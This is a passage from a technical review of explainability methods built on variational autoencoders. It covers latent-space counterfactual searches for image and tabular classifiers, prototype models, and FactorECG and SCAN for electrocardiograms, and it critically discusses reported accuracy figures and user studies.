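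Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, tried the pixel search on handwritten digits. Although they had trained the classifier to resist such noise, many of their dozens of attempts failed to produce a convincing digit. When they tried to turn a five into a one, they got a noisy image that resembled no digit.

With a decoder, the search can change only the code. If the code has ten latent factors, the image can move in only ten independent directions from any given code, and each direction changes many pixels together, much as they vary in the data. The faint noise that can change a classifier's decision is generally not a combination of these directions, so the search cannot produce it.

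Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues built two systems that work this way. In *xGEMs* (2018), they used the search to study classifiers. In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019), they used it in a system called REVISE to advise people on how to obtain a better decision. Both systems encode x, take small gradient steps from its code and stop when the decoded input changes class.

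The intermediate images in a search can also be informative. In one xGEMs example, the search started from an image of a five, and the target was a seven. The classifier labelled the intermediate images as eights, although they already looked like sevens to a person.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on a dataset of credit card clients, some of whom default. For one client, an earlier method that changes as few attributes as possible recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010. REVISE spread the change over several attributes. With a neural network as the classifier, it reduced the number of months with high spending from 6 to about 2 and the number of months overdue from 12 to less than 1. The result looks more like a real client with good credit, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the largest bill of the last six months, 1,549, is smaller than the latest bill, 2,060,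 which is impossible. The VAE had learned only approximately how the attributes vary together. REVISE also lowered the latest payment from 80 to 0, which makes little sense as a way to avoid default.

Searching the codes doesn't always prevent meaningless images either. Theobald and colleagues found that REVISE gave better digits than the pixel search, but one of its "ones" was an arbitrary symbol to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 99 per cent. They explain this by the lack of training images that lie between two classes, such as shapes halfway between a five and a one. With hardly any of these, the classifier can put its boundary anywhere among them, and its probability tends to jump from near 0 to near 1. The VAE also squeezes these rare images into a thin layer of the latent space. A short step can therefore take the search into the layer and across the boundary, where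 it stops because the probability is already high enough. Averaging over 50 classifiers barely helped. Their solution is to train a new classifier on the codes, but this doesn't explain the existing one.

### Looking for certainty instead of another class

Sometimes the puzzling thing about a decision is the classifier's doubt. CLUE, from Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, looks for a similar input about which the classifier is less uncertain. It needs no target class, because it replaces the classification loss with the entropy H of the predicted probabilities:

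H( f(g(z)) ) + λ · d( x, g(z) ).

For class probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the entropy H is 0.33 nats, about half its maximum for two classes. For an ambiguous digit with a malformed lower half, CLUE produced a clean digit with that half corrected. The difference between the two images shows what made the classifier uncertain. A single gradient step in pixel space also lowered the entropy, but only by adding noise.

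To check whether CLUE removes real ambiguity or just exploits quirks of the classifier, Antorán and colleagues trained a separate generative model on real data and treated it as the true source. They drew artificial data from it, trained a classifier and a VAE on that data, and used the source model to measure how ambiguous each counterfactual really was. They scored each method on how much true ambiguity it removed and how little it changed the input, with 0 as the best score and 1 the worst. On digits, CLUE scored 0.27, compared with 0.50 for a method that replaces selected pixels and 0.68 for gradient steps on the pixels. On a dataset with only four attributes, the replacement method did better than CLUE (0.51 against 0.64). So the latent search seems most useful for inputs with many dimensions, where noise is the greatest danger.

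The CLUE paper also tested whether the method helps people predict a classifier's behaviour. Each participant saw a case on which the classifier was uncertain, next to a similar case on which it was certain, and then judged whether it would be certain about a new case. The cases were short tables about law students or criminal defendants. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62 per cent when people had picked it from real data, 62 per cent when it was random, and 53 per cent when it came from a gradient step on the attributes. There were only ten participants per method, all graduate students in machine learning, but the difference is large. This test is also better evidence than a rating of how helpful an explanation feels, because a person who can predict a classifier's behaviour must have learned something about it.

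In CLUE, as in every search of this kind, reconstructing an input with the VAE can change it before the search begins. Small VAEs make ambiguous digits clearer when they reconstruct them, which makes the classifier more certain. The difference between the counterfactual and the original then includes changes unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty about the original. Antorán and colleagues recommend a more powerful VAE. One can also compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction of x instead of with x itself.

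### Latent shift and chest X-rays

The heat maps in Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, make this comparison with the reconstruction. Their method, latent shift, is also simpler than the searches above. It computes the gradient once, at the code z of the original image, and then moves along a straight line:

z_t = z + t · ∂f(g(z))/∂z.

Positive values of t strengthen the features that raise the classifier's prediction, and negative values remove them. The program extends t until the prediction has fallen by 30 per cent in one direction and risen by 5 per cent in the other, rather than using a distance term. It then decodes a series of codes along the line and joins the images into a short looping video. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, the video shows the heart shrinking and growing.

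The model is a plain autoencoder, without a VAE's prior, and its code has 4,608 numbers. Cohen and colleagues chose this size by eye. With larger codes, the changes became spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease, presumably because the extra capacity lets some of the noise back in. Codes that were too small lost details such as the ribs. Even at the chosen size, reconstruction alone lowered the classifiers' predictions by 0.12 on average for X-rays that showed the disease, so the autoencoder had lost some of what the classifiers respond to.

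Cohen and colleagues tested whether the explanations depend on the classifier by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. The heat maps from latent shift diverged from the originals faster than those from three gradient methods. Guided backpropagation, one of the three, gave nearly the same map even when much of the classifier was random.

Their reader study tested whether latent shift helps doctors recognise a classifier's mistakes. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 X-rays in which the classifier had detected one of six conditions. Half of these detections were wrong. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with maps from the three gradient methods and once with latent shift, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. Latent shift raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points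 (standard deviation 0.95, p = 0.01). Their confidence in wrong predictions, which would ideally have fallen, rose by 0.04 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

That benefit is small, and it is not the one the study was designed to find. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter report on the same study, highlights better results for two conditions. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points when the classifier was right and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong. For collapsed lung tissue, the figures were 0.23 and 0.03. These are the best two of six small groups, so chance may account for part of the difference. But the result for masses has a believable explanation. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the video made this obvious because the port shrank.

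One radiologist also came to suspect that the classifier was detecting pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The heat maps are consistent with this shortcut, since they hardly overlapped with the areas that experts had marked as pneumothorax. But the overlap was low for every method, and Cohen and colleagues note that the images may be too coarse to show the edge of the lung.

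### Rules from a neighbourhood of codes

A gradient search returns one counterfactual, or one line of them, and needs the classifier's derivatives. ABELE, from Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, needs only the classifier's answers and maps the decision in the area around the input. It uses an adversarial autoencoder. In place of a VAE's KL penalty, this has a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the encoder's codes from random draws from the prior, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. ABELE proceeds as follows:

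1. Encode the image and generate many codes near its own, using a genetic algorithm that looks for codes on both sides of the decision.
2. Discard codes that the discriminator considers unlike the prior, decode the others and let the classifier label the images.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts these labels from the codes. The tree's path for the original image is a rule, such as "z_1 is below 0.4 and z_3 is above 1".
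4. Find the paths that lead to a different label and break as few of the rule's conditions as possible.
5. Draw random codes that satisfy either the rule or one of these alternatives, and decode them.

The user sees the decoded images. Those that follow the original rule show how much the image can change without changing class, and the others show changes that are large enough to alter it. For a handwritten nine, the images suggested that the classifier keeps the label as long as the upper loop stays closed. The digit became a four when the loop had a gap and a seven when the lower part was too thin.

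The explanation depends on how well the tree imitates the classifier, so Guidotti and colleagues measured how often the two agreed on the decoded images. They compared the tree with LIME, a popular tool that hides regions of an image and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. ABELE's tree agreed with the classifier more often than LIME's model did when the classifier was a random forest, but slightly less often when it was a neural network. ABELE's results varied less from image to image in both cases.

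The researchers tested the images by using them as the training set for a simple program that gives each new image the label of the nearest example, not by showing them to people. With four examples or fewer, the program worked better with these images than with examples chosen by two established methods. But this test measures how well the examples represent the true classes, so an accurate explanation of a classifier that makes systematic mistakes should do badly on it.

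### GenFacts and time series

Realistic changes are harder to make in recordings with several channels. If a hand moves away from a radar sensor faster, its distance has to change to match, so a counterfactual that edits one channel alone may be physically impossible. *GenFacts* combines a latent search with a VAE trained for the purpose, whose code has 40 factors. The training objective adds a contrastive term to the usual terms and the classifier-consistency loss. This term pulls together the codes of inputs from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes.

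The search then minimises

−ln p + 0.5 · ‖g(z) − x‖² + 0.001 · ‖z‖²,

where p is again the probability of the target class. The last term keeps the code close to the centre of the prior. The search starts from the average code of several nearby examples of the target class, which succeeded more often than starting from the code of x.

There were two datasets. One contains radar recordings of five hand gestures, such as a push or a swipe to the left, and the other the pen movements of handwritten letters. *GenFacts* uses the letters mainly for illustration. In one example, the classifier had read an "h" as a "w", and the counterfactual showed how to write it more clearly. On the radar data, there were five competing methods:

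| Method | Distance from original | Reached target class | Plausible | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 63.4 | 100% | 68.8% | 38.6% |
| TSEvo | 50.6 | 100% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| CFProto | 1.8 | 52.5% | 0% | 2.1% |
| SPARCE | 450.6 | 94.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 28.8 | 100% | 71.9% | 5.5% |
| GenFacts | 97.5 | 100% | 87.5% | 90.4% |

A counterfactual counted as plausible if a set of outlier detectors accepted it and it was not unusually far from the training data. For the interpretability scores, five people looked at counterfactuals for diagonal swipes, which the classifier had never learned, and judged whether each one clearly showed how to correct the movement. GenFacts has a very large lead in interpretability. Its headline lead of 18.7 points in plausibility is over CoMTE, and its lead over Multi-SpaCE is only 15.6 points. All the plausibility scores are multiples of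 1/32, so they may be based on a small number of counterfactuals.

GenFacts changes the input more than any other method that always reached the target class. *GenFacts* defends this on the grounds that a small change is of no use if nobody can perform it. That argument is convincing for teaching someone to swipe properly, but less so for explaining the classifier. When the search ran without its classification loss, 81.3 per cent of the results still reached the target class, because the search had started from typical examples of that class. Much of each counterfactual therefore comes from what the VAE has learned about good swipes, and a plausible counterfactual can be unfaithful to the classifier. The consistency loss might reduce this problem, but *GenFacts* reports no experiment without it.

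### From single decisions to a summary

Explanations of a thousand single decisions don't yet describe the classifier. The simplest way to combine them is to average the changes of code that the searches found:

Δ = (1/N) · Σ_i (z′_i − z_i).

Decoding z and z + Δ for a few typical inputs would then show what generally changes the classifier's decision from one class to the other.

In one case this works almost perfectly. If the classifier's score is a linear function of the code, w·z + b, the shortest change that brings an input to the boundary is

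z′ − z = −(w·z + b) · w / ‖w‖².

This change points in the same direction for all inputs on the same side of the boundary and differs only in length, so averaging the changes loses only their individual lengths.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease if *either* of two factors is above 1. Half of the diagnosed patients have the codes (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2). The first group needs the change (−1, 0) and the second (0, −1), so the average change is (−0.5, −0.5). Applying it to the first group gives (1.5, −0.5). The first factor is still above 1, so the diagnosis stays the same, and so does the second group's. A reader could wrongly conclude from the average that the classifier weighs the two factors together, when either one is enough. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the average, as with the very thin and very thick strokes mentioned earlier.

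In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) directly learn one change for a whole group of uncertain inputs. Their method, GLAM-CLUE, looks for a vector θ that can be added to the code of any input in the group so that the result decodes to an image close to one the classifier is certain about. A penalty on the size of θ keeps the change small. For handwritten fours, a single vector did about as well as separate CLUE searches and was about 200 times faster per image. The resulting images also stayed much closer to the originals than those made by adding the difference between the average codes of the certain and uncertain fours.

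The fours are a favourable case because they are all variants of one shape. Ley and colleagues expect a single vector to fail at making uncertain inputs from every class certain. A neural network could compute a suitable change for each input, but they warn that the explanation might then no longer be global. They also show that a single input can have several good counterfactuals. An ambiguous digit could become either a clear seven or a clear nine, and which of these enters an average may depend only on where the search began.

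Counting outcomes avoids some of these problems. In the xGEMs study, Joshi and colleagues compared two classifiers that tell black hair from blond. One was trained on all such faces in a celebrity dataset, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. For each face, they searched for a counterfactual with the other hair colour and used a separate classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had also changed. It changed for 17 per cent of faces with the ordinary classifier and 43 per cent with the biased one.

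The classifier doesn't account for all of the 17 per cent. Among black-haired men, the share was 46 per cent even for the ordinary classifier, probably because blond men are rare in the dataset and the generative model tends to draw blond people as women. But both classifiers used the same generative model, so the difference between them must come from the classifiers. That difference varied by group, with the share rising from 5 to 50 per cent among blond women but staying below 2 per cent among black-haired women.

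Necessity and sufficiency scores turn this kind of counting into a general summary. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define them for an attribute A and a positive decision:

- Necessity: among inputs that have A and receive the positive decision, the share that would lose it without A.
- Sufficiency: among inputs that lack A and receive the negative decision, the share that would gain the positive one with A.

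Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumonia in 80 X-rays with cloudy lungs, and clearing the lungs in these images reverses 60 of the diagnoses. The necessity of cloudiness is then 0.75. If clouding the lungs in 200 X-rays without a diagnosis produces only 20 new diagnoses, the sufficiency of cloudiness is 0.1. The classifier's pneumonia diagnoses usually depend on cloudy lungs, but they also depend on something else.

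To compute the scores, Alipour and colleagues trained a network that takes a latent code and a desired attribute and returns a nearby code. A GAN turns that code into an image that has the attribute, as judged by an attribute classifier. They used this method to test an attractiveness classifier on 200 generated faces. Adding heavy makeup or blond hair, or making the face look younger, was most likely to change the decision from "unattractive" to "attractive". Adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to do the reverse.

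Alipour and colleagues checked their method by explaining a logistic regression whose weights they knew, and the scores largely agreed with the weights. However, this regression took its inputs from the same attribute classifier that had guided the changes, so unlike an ordinary image classifier, it could not respond to anything else that changed in the images. They concede that their method does not separate the effects of different attributes. If making a face bald also makes it look older and more masculine, the score for baldness includes the effects of all three.

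The scores can also mislead when a classifier accepts alternatives. Take the classifier that diagnoses a disease if either of two factors is high, and suppose that half of the patients with a high first factor also have a high second one. Lowering the first factor changes the decision only for the other half, so its necessity is 0.5. If every patient had both, the necessity of each factor would be zero, even though the classifier uses only these two factors. Lowering both together would reveal their effect, but each added factor doubles the number of combinations to test.

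## Building the classifier on the latent factors

The methods described so far test what an existing classifier responds to. The classifier may combine properties in any way, so analysts have to do the laborious work of testing the combinations one by one. The alternative is to train a new classifier that receives only the VAE's latent factors and combines them in a way simple enough to read.

### Reading a weight together with a traversal

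If p is the probability of the disease, a logistic regression on the factors models the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a constant b plus the sum of each factor times its weight w_j. Raising factor j by 1 adds w_j to the log-odds, whatever the values of the other factors. This multiplies the odds by exp(w_j), the factor's odds ratio.

A made-up model of heart failure might have b = −3 and two factors. The first has a weight of 0.7, and its traversal shows the heart beating faster from left to right. The second has a weight of −0.5, and its traversal shows an inverted T wave turning upright. A patient with a value of 0 for both has log-odds of −3, or a probability of 5 per cent. A patient with values of 2 and −1 has log-odds of −3 + 1.4 + 0.5 = −1.1, or a probability of 25 per cent, with 1.4 coming from the fast heartbeat and 0.5 from the inverted T wave. Without the fast heartbeat, the probability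 would be 8 per cent.

The weights thus explain the classifier globally, and the products of weights and factor values explain individual predictions locally. To compare weights, one has to multiply each by the standard deviation of its factor across the dataset, because a large weight on a factor that hardly varies has little effect.

This arithmetic is exact, but it starts from the output of the encoder, an opaque deep network. The traversal images come from the decoder, which plays no part in the decision. They show what the classifier's weights act on only if encoding the decoder's output returns roughly the code that produced it. For example, if the encoder raises a factor in response to both a fast heartbeat and electrical noise, but the decoder reproduces only the heartbeat, the traversal would omit part of what the classifier responds to.

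### FactorECG

In *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) built FactorECG by training a beta-VAE on 1,144,331 median beats from 251,473 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. The model used 21 of its 32 factors. Factor 10 has a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate, even though a median beat shows only one heartbeat. Varying this factor changes the length of the QT interval (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave) and the visible remains of the previous beat's T wave. Other matches with standard measurements are looser. The factor that best matches QRS duration has a correlation of only −0.47 with it, so a weight on that factor is not simply a weight on QRS duration.

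Van de Leur and colleagues compared classifiers built on the factors with a black-box network that also received median beats and had an architecture similar to that of the VAE's encoder. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

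| Task | Model built on the factors | AUC with factors | AUC of black box | Simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ECG diagnoses (average) | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.73 (rule-based program) |
| Ejection fraction below 35% | Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.91 | not reported |
| Death within one year | Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 (age and sex only) |

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each heartbeat pumps out. Five cardiologists had labelled the 965 test recordings for the standard diagnoses.

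Van de Leur and colleagues conclude from these results that a model can be explainable without losing accuracy. The averages support this fairly well, but the black box was better at detecting thickened heart muscle and low QRS voltage. Both diagnoses depend on the height of the R wave, the tall spike in the QRS complex, which the VAE did not always reproduce correctly. Its reconstructions were also worst for some rare and dangerous conditions. The correlation between original and reconstruction averaged 0.90, but it was only 0.62 to 0.70 for ventricular tachycardia and for ST elevation that suggested a heart attack.

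The model is also less readable than the description "inherently explainable" implies. Van de Leur and colleagues used logistic regression only for the standard diagnoses. For the other two tasks, they wanted the best possible performance and chose XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They explained its predictions with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs. In these two tasks, a person can inspect the factors but cannot read the rule that combines them.

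The explanations showed that ST elevation, which often indicates an acute heart attack, was one of the most important signs of a low ejection fraction. Van de Leur and colleagues infer that the model partly detects patients whose hearts pump badly because of an ongoing heart attack. Such patients come to large hospitals but would be rare in a screening programme, where the model might therefore do worse.

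### The exchange over heatmaps

A letter to the journal that published the study objected that the study had compared accuracy but offered no evidence that its explanations were better than heatmaps. The letter also questioned the need for a VAE if the factors correspond to standard measurements, which could be used directly as inputs to the model.

Van de Leur, Hassink and van Es (2022) replied in *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods* with the familiar objection that a heatmap marks a place in the recording but not the property that matters there. Heatmaps also explain one recording at a time, and researchers who publish a few examples may pick those that confirm what they expected. According to the reply, standard measurements do not predict as well as the factors. Van de Leur and colleagues present keeping the VAE separate from the simple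 model as a strength, because the same VAE can serve many tasks, including ones with few patients.

These are good arguments against heatmaps, and the answer about standard measurements is relevant. But the reply cites no experiment in which doctors or researchers understood a model better with FactorECG. It also stresses that a trained VAE always gives the same factors for the same ECG, which makes the explanations repeatable but not necessarily true.

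The evidence against heatmaps has since grown. In *Signal or noise?* (2026), from the same hospital, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues tested 12 heatmap methods on networks trained with 873,710 ECGs. Maps from different families of methods hardly correlated. For each of nine diagnoses, the team trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods, maps from two such networks had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad, which averages a saliency map over noisy copies of the input, was the most consistent at 0.82. But it was one of three methods whose maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the team replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, so some of its consistency may come from the ECG itself rather than from what the networks learned.

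Two networks may reach the same accuracy with different features, so low consistency does not always mean there is a flaw in the method. Arends and colleagues suggest that inherently interpretable models or counterfactuals may serve doctors better, but they did not test a VAE in the same way.

### How much information the factors hold

Patlatzoglou and colleagues measured what the readable design costs. They used 1,169,387 ECGs from a hospital in Boston and, for their largest VAE, another 2,202,555 from primary care in Brazil. Each median beat lasts 1.2 seconds and has eight leads, which record the heart's activity from different angles. To control the amount of information in the code, they trained the VAE to maximise

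E[ log p(x|z) ] − β · | KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − C |.

C is the target capacity in nats, the limit that rises during training. With β = 10, missing the target by one nat costs 10, so the KL divergence stays close to C. They then predicted each patient's age, sex and death within five years from the factors, using both a linear model and a small neural network:

| Capacity (nats) | Informative factors | Reconstruction error (mV) | Age error in years, linear | Age error in years, neural network | Mortality AUC, linear | Mortality AUC, neural network |
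|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 0.014 | 10.85 | 9.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 23 | 0.011 | 10.49 | 9.29 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.010 | 10.17 | 8.93 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 51 | 0.007 | 10.07 | 8.52 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Reconstructions from even the smallest code had a median correlation of 0.98 with the originals, but they missed some QRS peaks and T-wave shapes. The neural network's error in predicting age was also more than a year higher with the smallest code than with the largest. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a code contains the information needed for classification.

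Increasing the capacity from 25 to 200 nats reduced the neural network's age error by 1.19 years, but the linear model's by only 0.78. Much of the added information must be in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. The reader also has to look at 51 traversals instead of 18. Adding the Brazilian recordings raised the capacity to 250 nats and the number of informative factors to 80. Patlatzoglou and colleagues used this VAE for everything that follows.

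### SCAN: from factors to labels and back

A linear model predicts age from an ECG, but it doesn't show what a typical 80-year-old's ECG looks like, because many different latent codes give the same predicted age. Patlatzoglou and colleagues therefore adapted the symbol-concept association network (SCAN), originally developed for images.

SCAN is a second VAE that works on labels instead of ECGs. Its encoder turns a label y, such as an age, into a distribution over the same factors that the ECG's VAE uses. Its decoder turns a code back into a label. The ECG's VAE stays frozen while SCAN trains on pairs of ECGs and labels to maximise

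E[ log p(y|z) ] − β · KL( q(z|y) ‖ p(z) ) − λ · KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z|y) ).

The first two terms are those of a beta-VAE, with labels in place of inputs. The last term links the two VAEs. It is large when q(z|y) gives little probability to the code of an ECG with label y, so q(z|y) has to cover the codes of all patients with that label. For example, if the codes of 80-year-olds have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on some factor, the last term alone would give q(z|y) the same mean and standard deviation. On a factor unrelated to age, their codes would be spread like everyone else's, and q(z|y) would match the prior. A narrow, shifted q(z|y) therefore indicates that the factor is associated with the label.

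After training, the ECG's encoder followed by SCAN's decoder gives a prediction, and SCAN's encoder followed by the ECG's decoder gives a picture of the heartbeat that goes with a label. Cardiologists know all the signs that appeared in these pictures. As age increased, the PR and QT intervals became longer and the QRS complex became lower and broader. Higher mortality risk went with broad QRS complexes, flat or inverted T waves and missing P waves.

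However, the pictures show differences between patients rather than how the classifier makes its decisions. SCAN's encoder learns how ECGs differ between people with different labels, including differences that its decoder may not use when predicting the label. Confounding can also affect the pictures. Because older people are more likely to die, the mortality pictures must partly show ageing. Broader QRS complexes and a leftward shift of the heart's electrical axis appear for both labels. Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained a separate SCAN for each label, but they point out that training on several labels together would let researchers study such overlaps.

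### What each restriction costs

Patlatzoglou and colleagues then compared six models on the same patients. A ResNet is a common type of deep network, here trained directly on ECGs:

| Model | Age error (years) | Sex (AUC) | Mortality (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet on 10-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ResNet on median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ResNet on VAE reconstruction | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
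| Neural network on factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model on factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The ages in the Boston data have a standard deviation of 16.4 years. If they followed a normal distribution, always guessing the average age would give an error of about 13 years. The linear model improves on this baseline a little over half as much as the best ResNet does, and SCAN about 40 per cent as much.

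Reducing a ten-second recording to a median beat hardly affects predictions of age and sex but lowers the AUC for mortality, probably because the median beat leaves out the rhythm and any rare irregular beats. Passing the median beats through the VAE lowers performance by another 5.19 per cent on average across the three tasks. The small neural network does about as well on the 80 latent factors as the ResNet does on whole reconstructed beats. Replacing this neural network with a linear model causes the largest drop, 11.22 per cent. SCAN's performance is a further 5.33 per cent lower.

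So most of the loss in performance comes from requiring that a person can understand how the factors combine. This also explains much of the apparent conflict with FactorECG. FactorECG predicted mortality and ejection fraction with boosted trees, which can combine factors in complicated ways, and it lost little or no performance. Its logistic regression also did well, but on diagnoses that cardiologists make from visible shapes and intervals. There is no similarly simple rule for estimating a person's age from a heartbeat.

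A further test gave each ResNet the other's type of input without retraining. The ResNet trained on original median beats did 9.15 per cent worse on average when it received their reconstructions. This drop is a reconstruction gap, a change in a classifier's outputs or accuracy when reconstructions replace its inputs. The ResNet trained on reconstructions did 0.73 per cent better when it received the originals. Its predictions for originals and reconstructions had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the ResNet trained on originals.

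An existing classifier loses 9.15 per cent when the VAE removes details that the classifier has learned to use. The loss is only 5.19 per cent for a classifier trained without those details, because it learns to make better use of what remains. The larger figure is the relevant one for using this VAE to explain the original ResNet.

The signals that the VAE removes may not all be worth keeping. Patlatzoglou and colleagues mention pacemaker spikes and faint, rapid signals that often come from muscles. A network may use such signals as shortcuts because they happen to correlate with the label in one hospital's data. If so, part of the measured drop in performance comes from losing those shortcuts. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so this comparison cannot separate shortcuts from real signs of disease.

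### Letting labels shape the factors

The VAEs behind FactorECG and SCAN learned their factors without labels, so nothing in their training favored factors that suit a linear model. Supervised VAEs learn the factors and the classifier together.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, divide the code into class factors and nuisance factors, much as in Chroma-VAE, and give the classifier only the class factors. They use this classifier to make the decisions, whereas Yang and colleagues discarded theirs. During training, one encoder receives the image and its label, and another receives only the image. A KL term pulls their outputs together so that the model can classify new images without labels.

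This approach explains the classifier by showing what it ignores. Changing an image's nuisance factors while keeping its class factors should produce images that all belong to the same class. For a handwritten three, the width of the upper and lower parts varied while the class stayed the same. A saliency map then showed what did matter by measuring how far the class factors of a changed image differed from those of the original. It highlighted the point where the upper and lower strokes meet.

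This invariance holds by construction in the latent code, but it holds in the images only if the encoder gives the decoded image the same class factors as before. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez checked this by replacing the nuisance factors of test images with random values, decoding the results and classifying them again. Their model kept the original label more often than an earlier semi-supervised VAE, but the most accurate version became less reliable when the random values had a much larger spread than the prior. For the images they interpreted, they limited the spread and kept only those that retained their class. This makes the pictures clean but leaves out the images that changed class, which would show where the explanation fails.

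The best versions of their model classified 98.2 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, 90.8 per cent of photographed house numbers and 73.6 per cent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The semi-supervised VAE reached 97.4, 84.4 and 63.1 per cent. The comparison did not include an ordinary classifier, so these figures do not show how much accuracy is lost by using the readable code.

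### Prototypes that determine the weights

The Gaussian Discriminant VAE offers such a comparison. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, give each class its own normal distribution of codes. The mean of this distribution is the class's prototype, and the decoder can draw it. Bayes' theorem then turns the distributions into a classifier with no additional parameters. If two classes, c and k, have the same variance σ_j² on each factor j, the log-odds of class c are a weighted sum of the factors with weights

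w_j = (μ_cj − μ_kj) / σ_j²,

where μ_cj and μ_kj are the prototypes' values on factor j. A factor counts for more if the prototypes are far apart on it and if codes vary little around them. Suppose there is one factor with prototypes at 1 and −1 and a variance of 0.5, and both classes are equally common. The weight is 4, so a code of 0.2 has log-odds of 0.8, or a probability of 69 per cent.

GdVAE's encoder takes an image and a class as input, but the model has to predict the class. The model starts with the overall frequency of each class, uses these frequencies to draw latent codes, classifies the codes, and uses the resulting probabilities to draw better ones. It repeats this a few times to reach its final prediction.

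Counterfactuals don't require a search, because the log-odds are a linear function of the code. The shortest move that brings the log-odds to the requested value is again along the weight vector. In the example, a probability of 50 per cent means log-odds of 0, and the code moves from 0.2 to 0. Another option is to move the code straight towards the prototype of the other class, which shows more of the classifier's general rule but changes the image more.

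Either route finds a code to which the classifier assigns exactly the requested probability, but the classifier may assign a different probability to the decoded image. Haselhoff and colleagues added a consistency loss that decodes a counterfactual, encodes it again and penalises the difference between the two codes. They then requested probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent and measured what the classifier gave the decoded images. Even with this loss, the typical error (root mean squared error) for their best version of the shortest route was about 9 percentage points on digits and 19 on faces.

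GdVAE came close to the accuracy of a black box with the same architecture when classifying digits and the apparent gender of faces. On CIFAR-10, it reached 65.1 per cent, compared with 69.0 for the black box. Both scores are low for this dataset because Haselhoff and colleagues kept all the networks small to isolate the effect of the design.

The prototypes of their smile classifier looked female, which they take as a sign of possible bias. The classifier was slightly more accurate for women than for men (91.1 against 89.9 per cent), though the figure for men varied by more than a point between training runs. But the weights depend on the difference between the prototypes, so if both look equally female, gender cancels out in the decision. An analyst should therefore look at how the prototypes differ.

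### Many prototypes without fixed classes

A single prototype per class can't represent a varied class such as sandals, which includes flip-flops and high heels. ProtoVAE, an earlier model, allows several prototypes per class, but they tend to crowd together and decode to blurred averages. Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, instead use a prior made of many normal distributions. Each distribution's mean is a prototype, and no prototype belongs to a class in advance. For every image, the encoder estimates the probability q_k(x) that it belongs to distribution k. The score for class c is

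Σ_k W_ck · q_k(x),

so the explanation of a decision might be that the image is 70 per cent prototype 12 and 30 per cent prototype 31, and that both count towards "coat".

Blanchard and colleagues compared the model with ProtoVAE and with PanVAE, which uses a different method to spread its prototypes. ProtoGMVAE was slightly less accurate:

| Dataset | ProtoGMVAE | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
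| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Clothes | 91.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| House numbers | 90.0% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 84.6% | 83.9% |

ProtoGMVAE's prototypes represented the data better. On images of clothes, the average squared difference between an image and its matching prototype was 0.0023, compared with 0.0076 for ProtoVAE and 0.0071 for PanVAE. In another test, the models learned to separate odd from even digits using data in which some digits were much rarer than others. ProtoGMVAE's 20 prototypes included every digit, while most of ProtoVAE's were abstract shapes.

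Blanchard and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to their prior, which places images that look alike close together and so makes it harder to separate classes that look alike. Adding prototypes did not help. Accuracy on the clothing images stayed between 91.3 and 91.6 per cent as the number of prototypes rose from 20 to 150.

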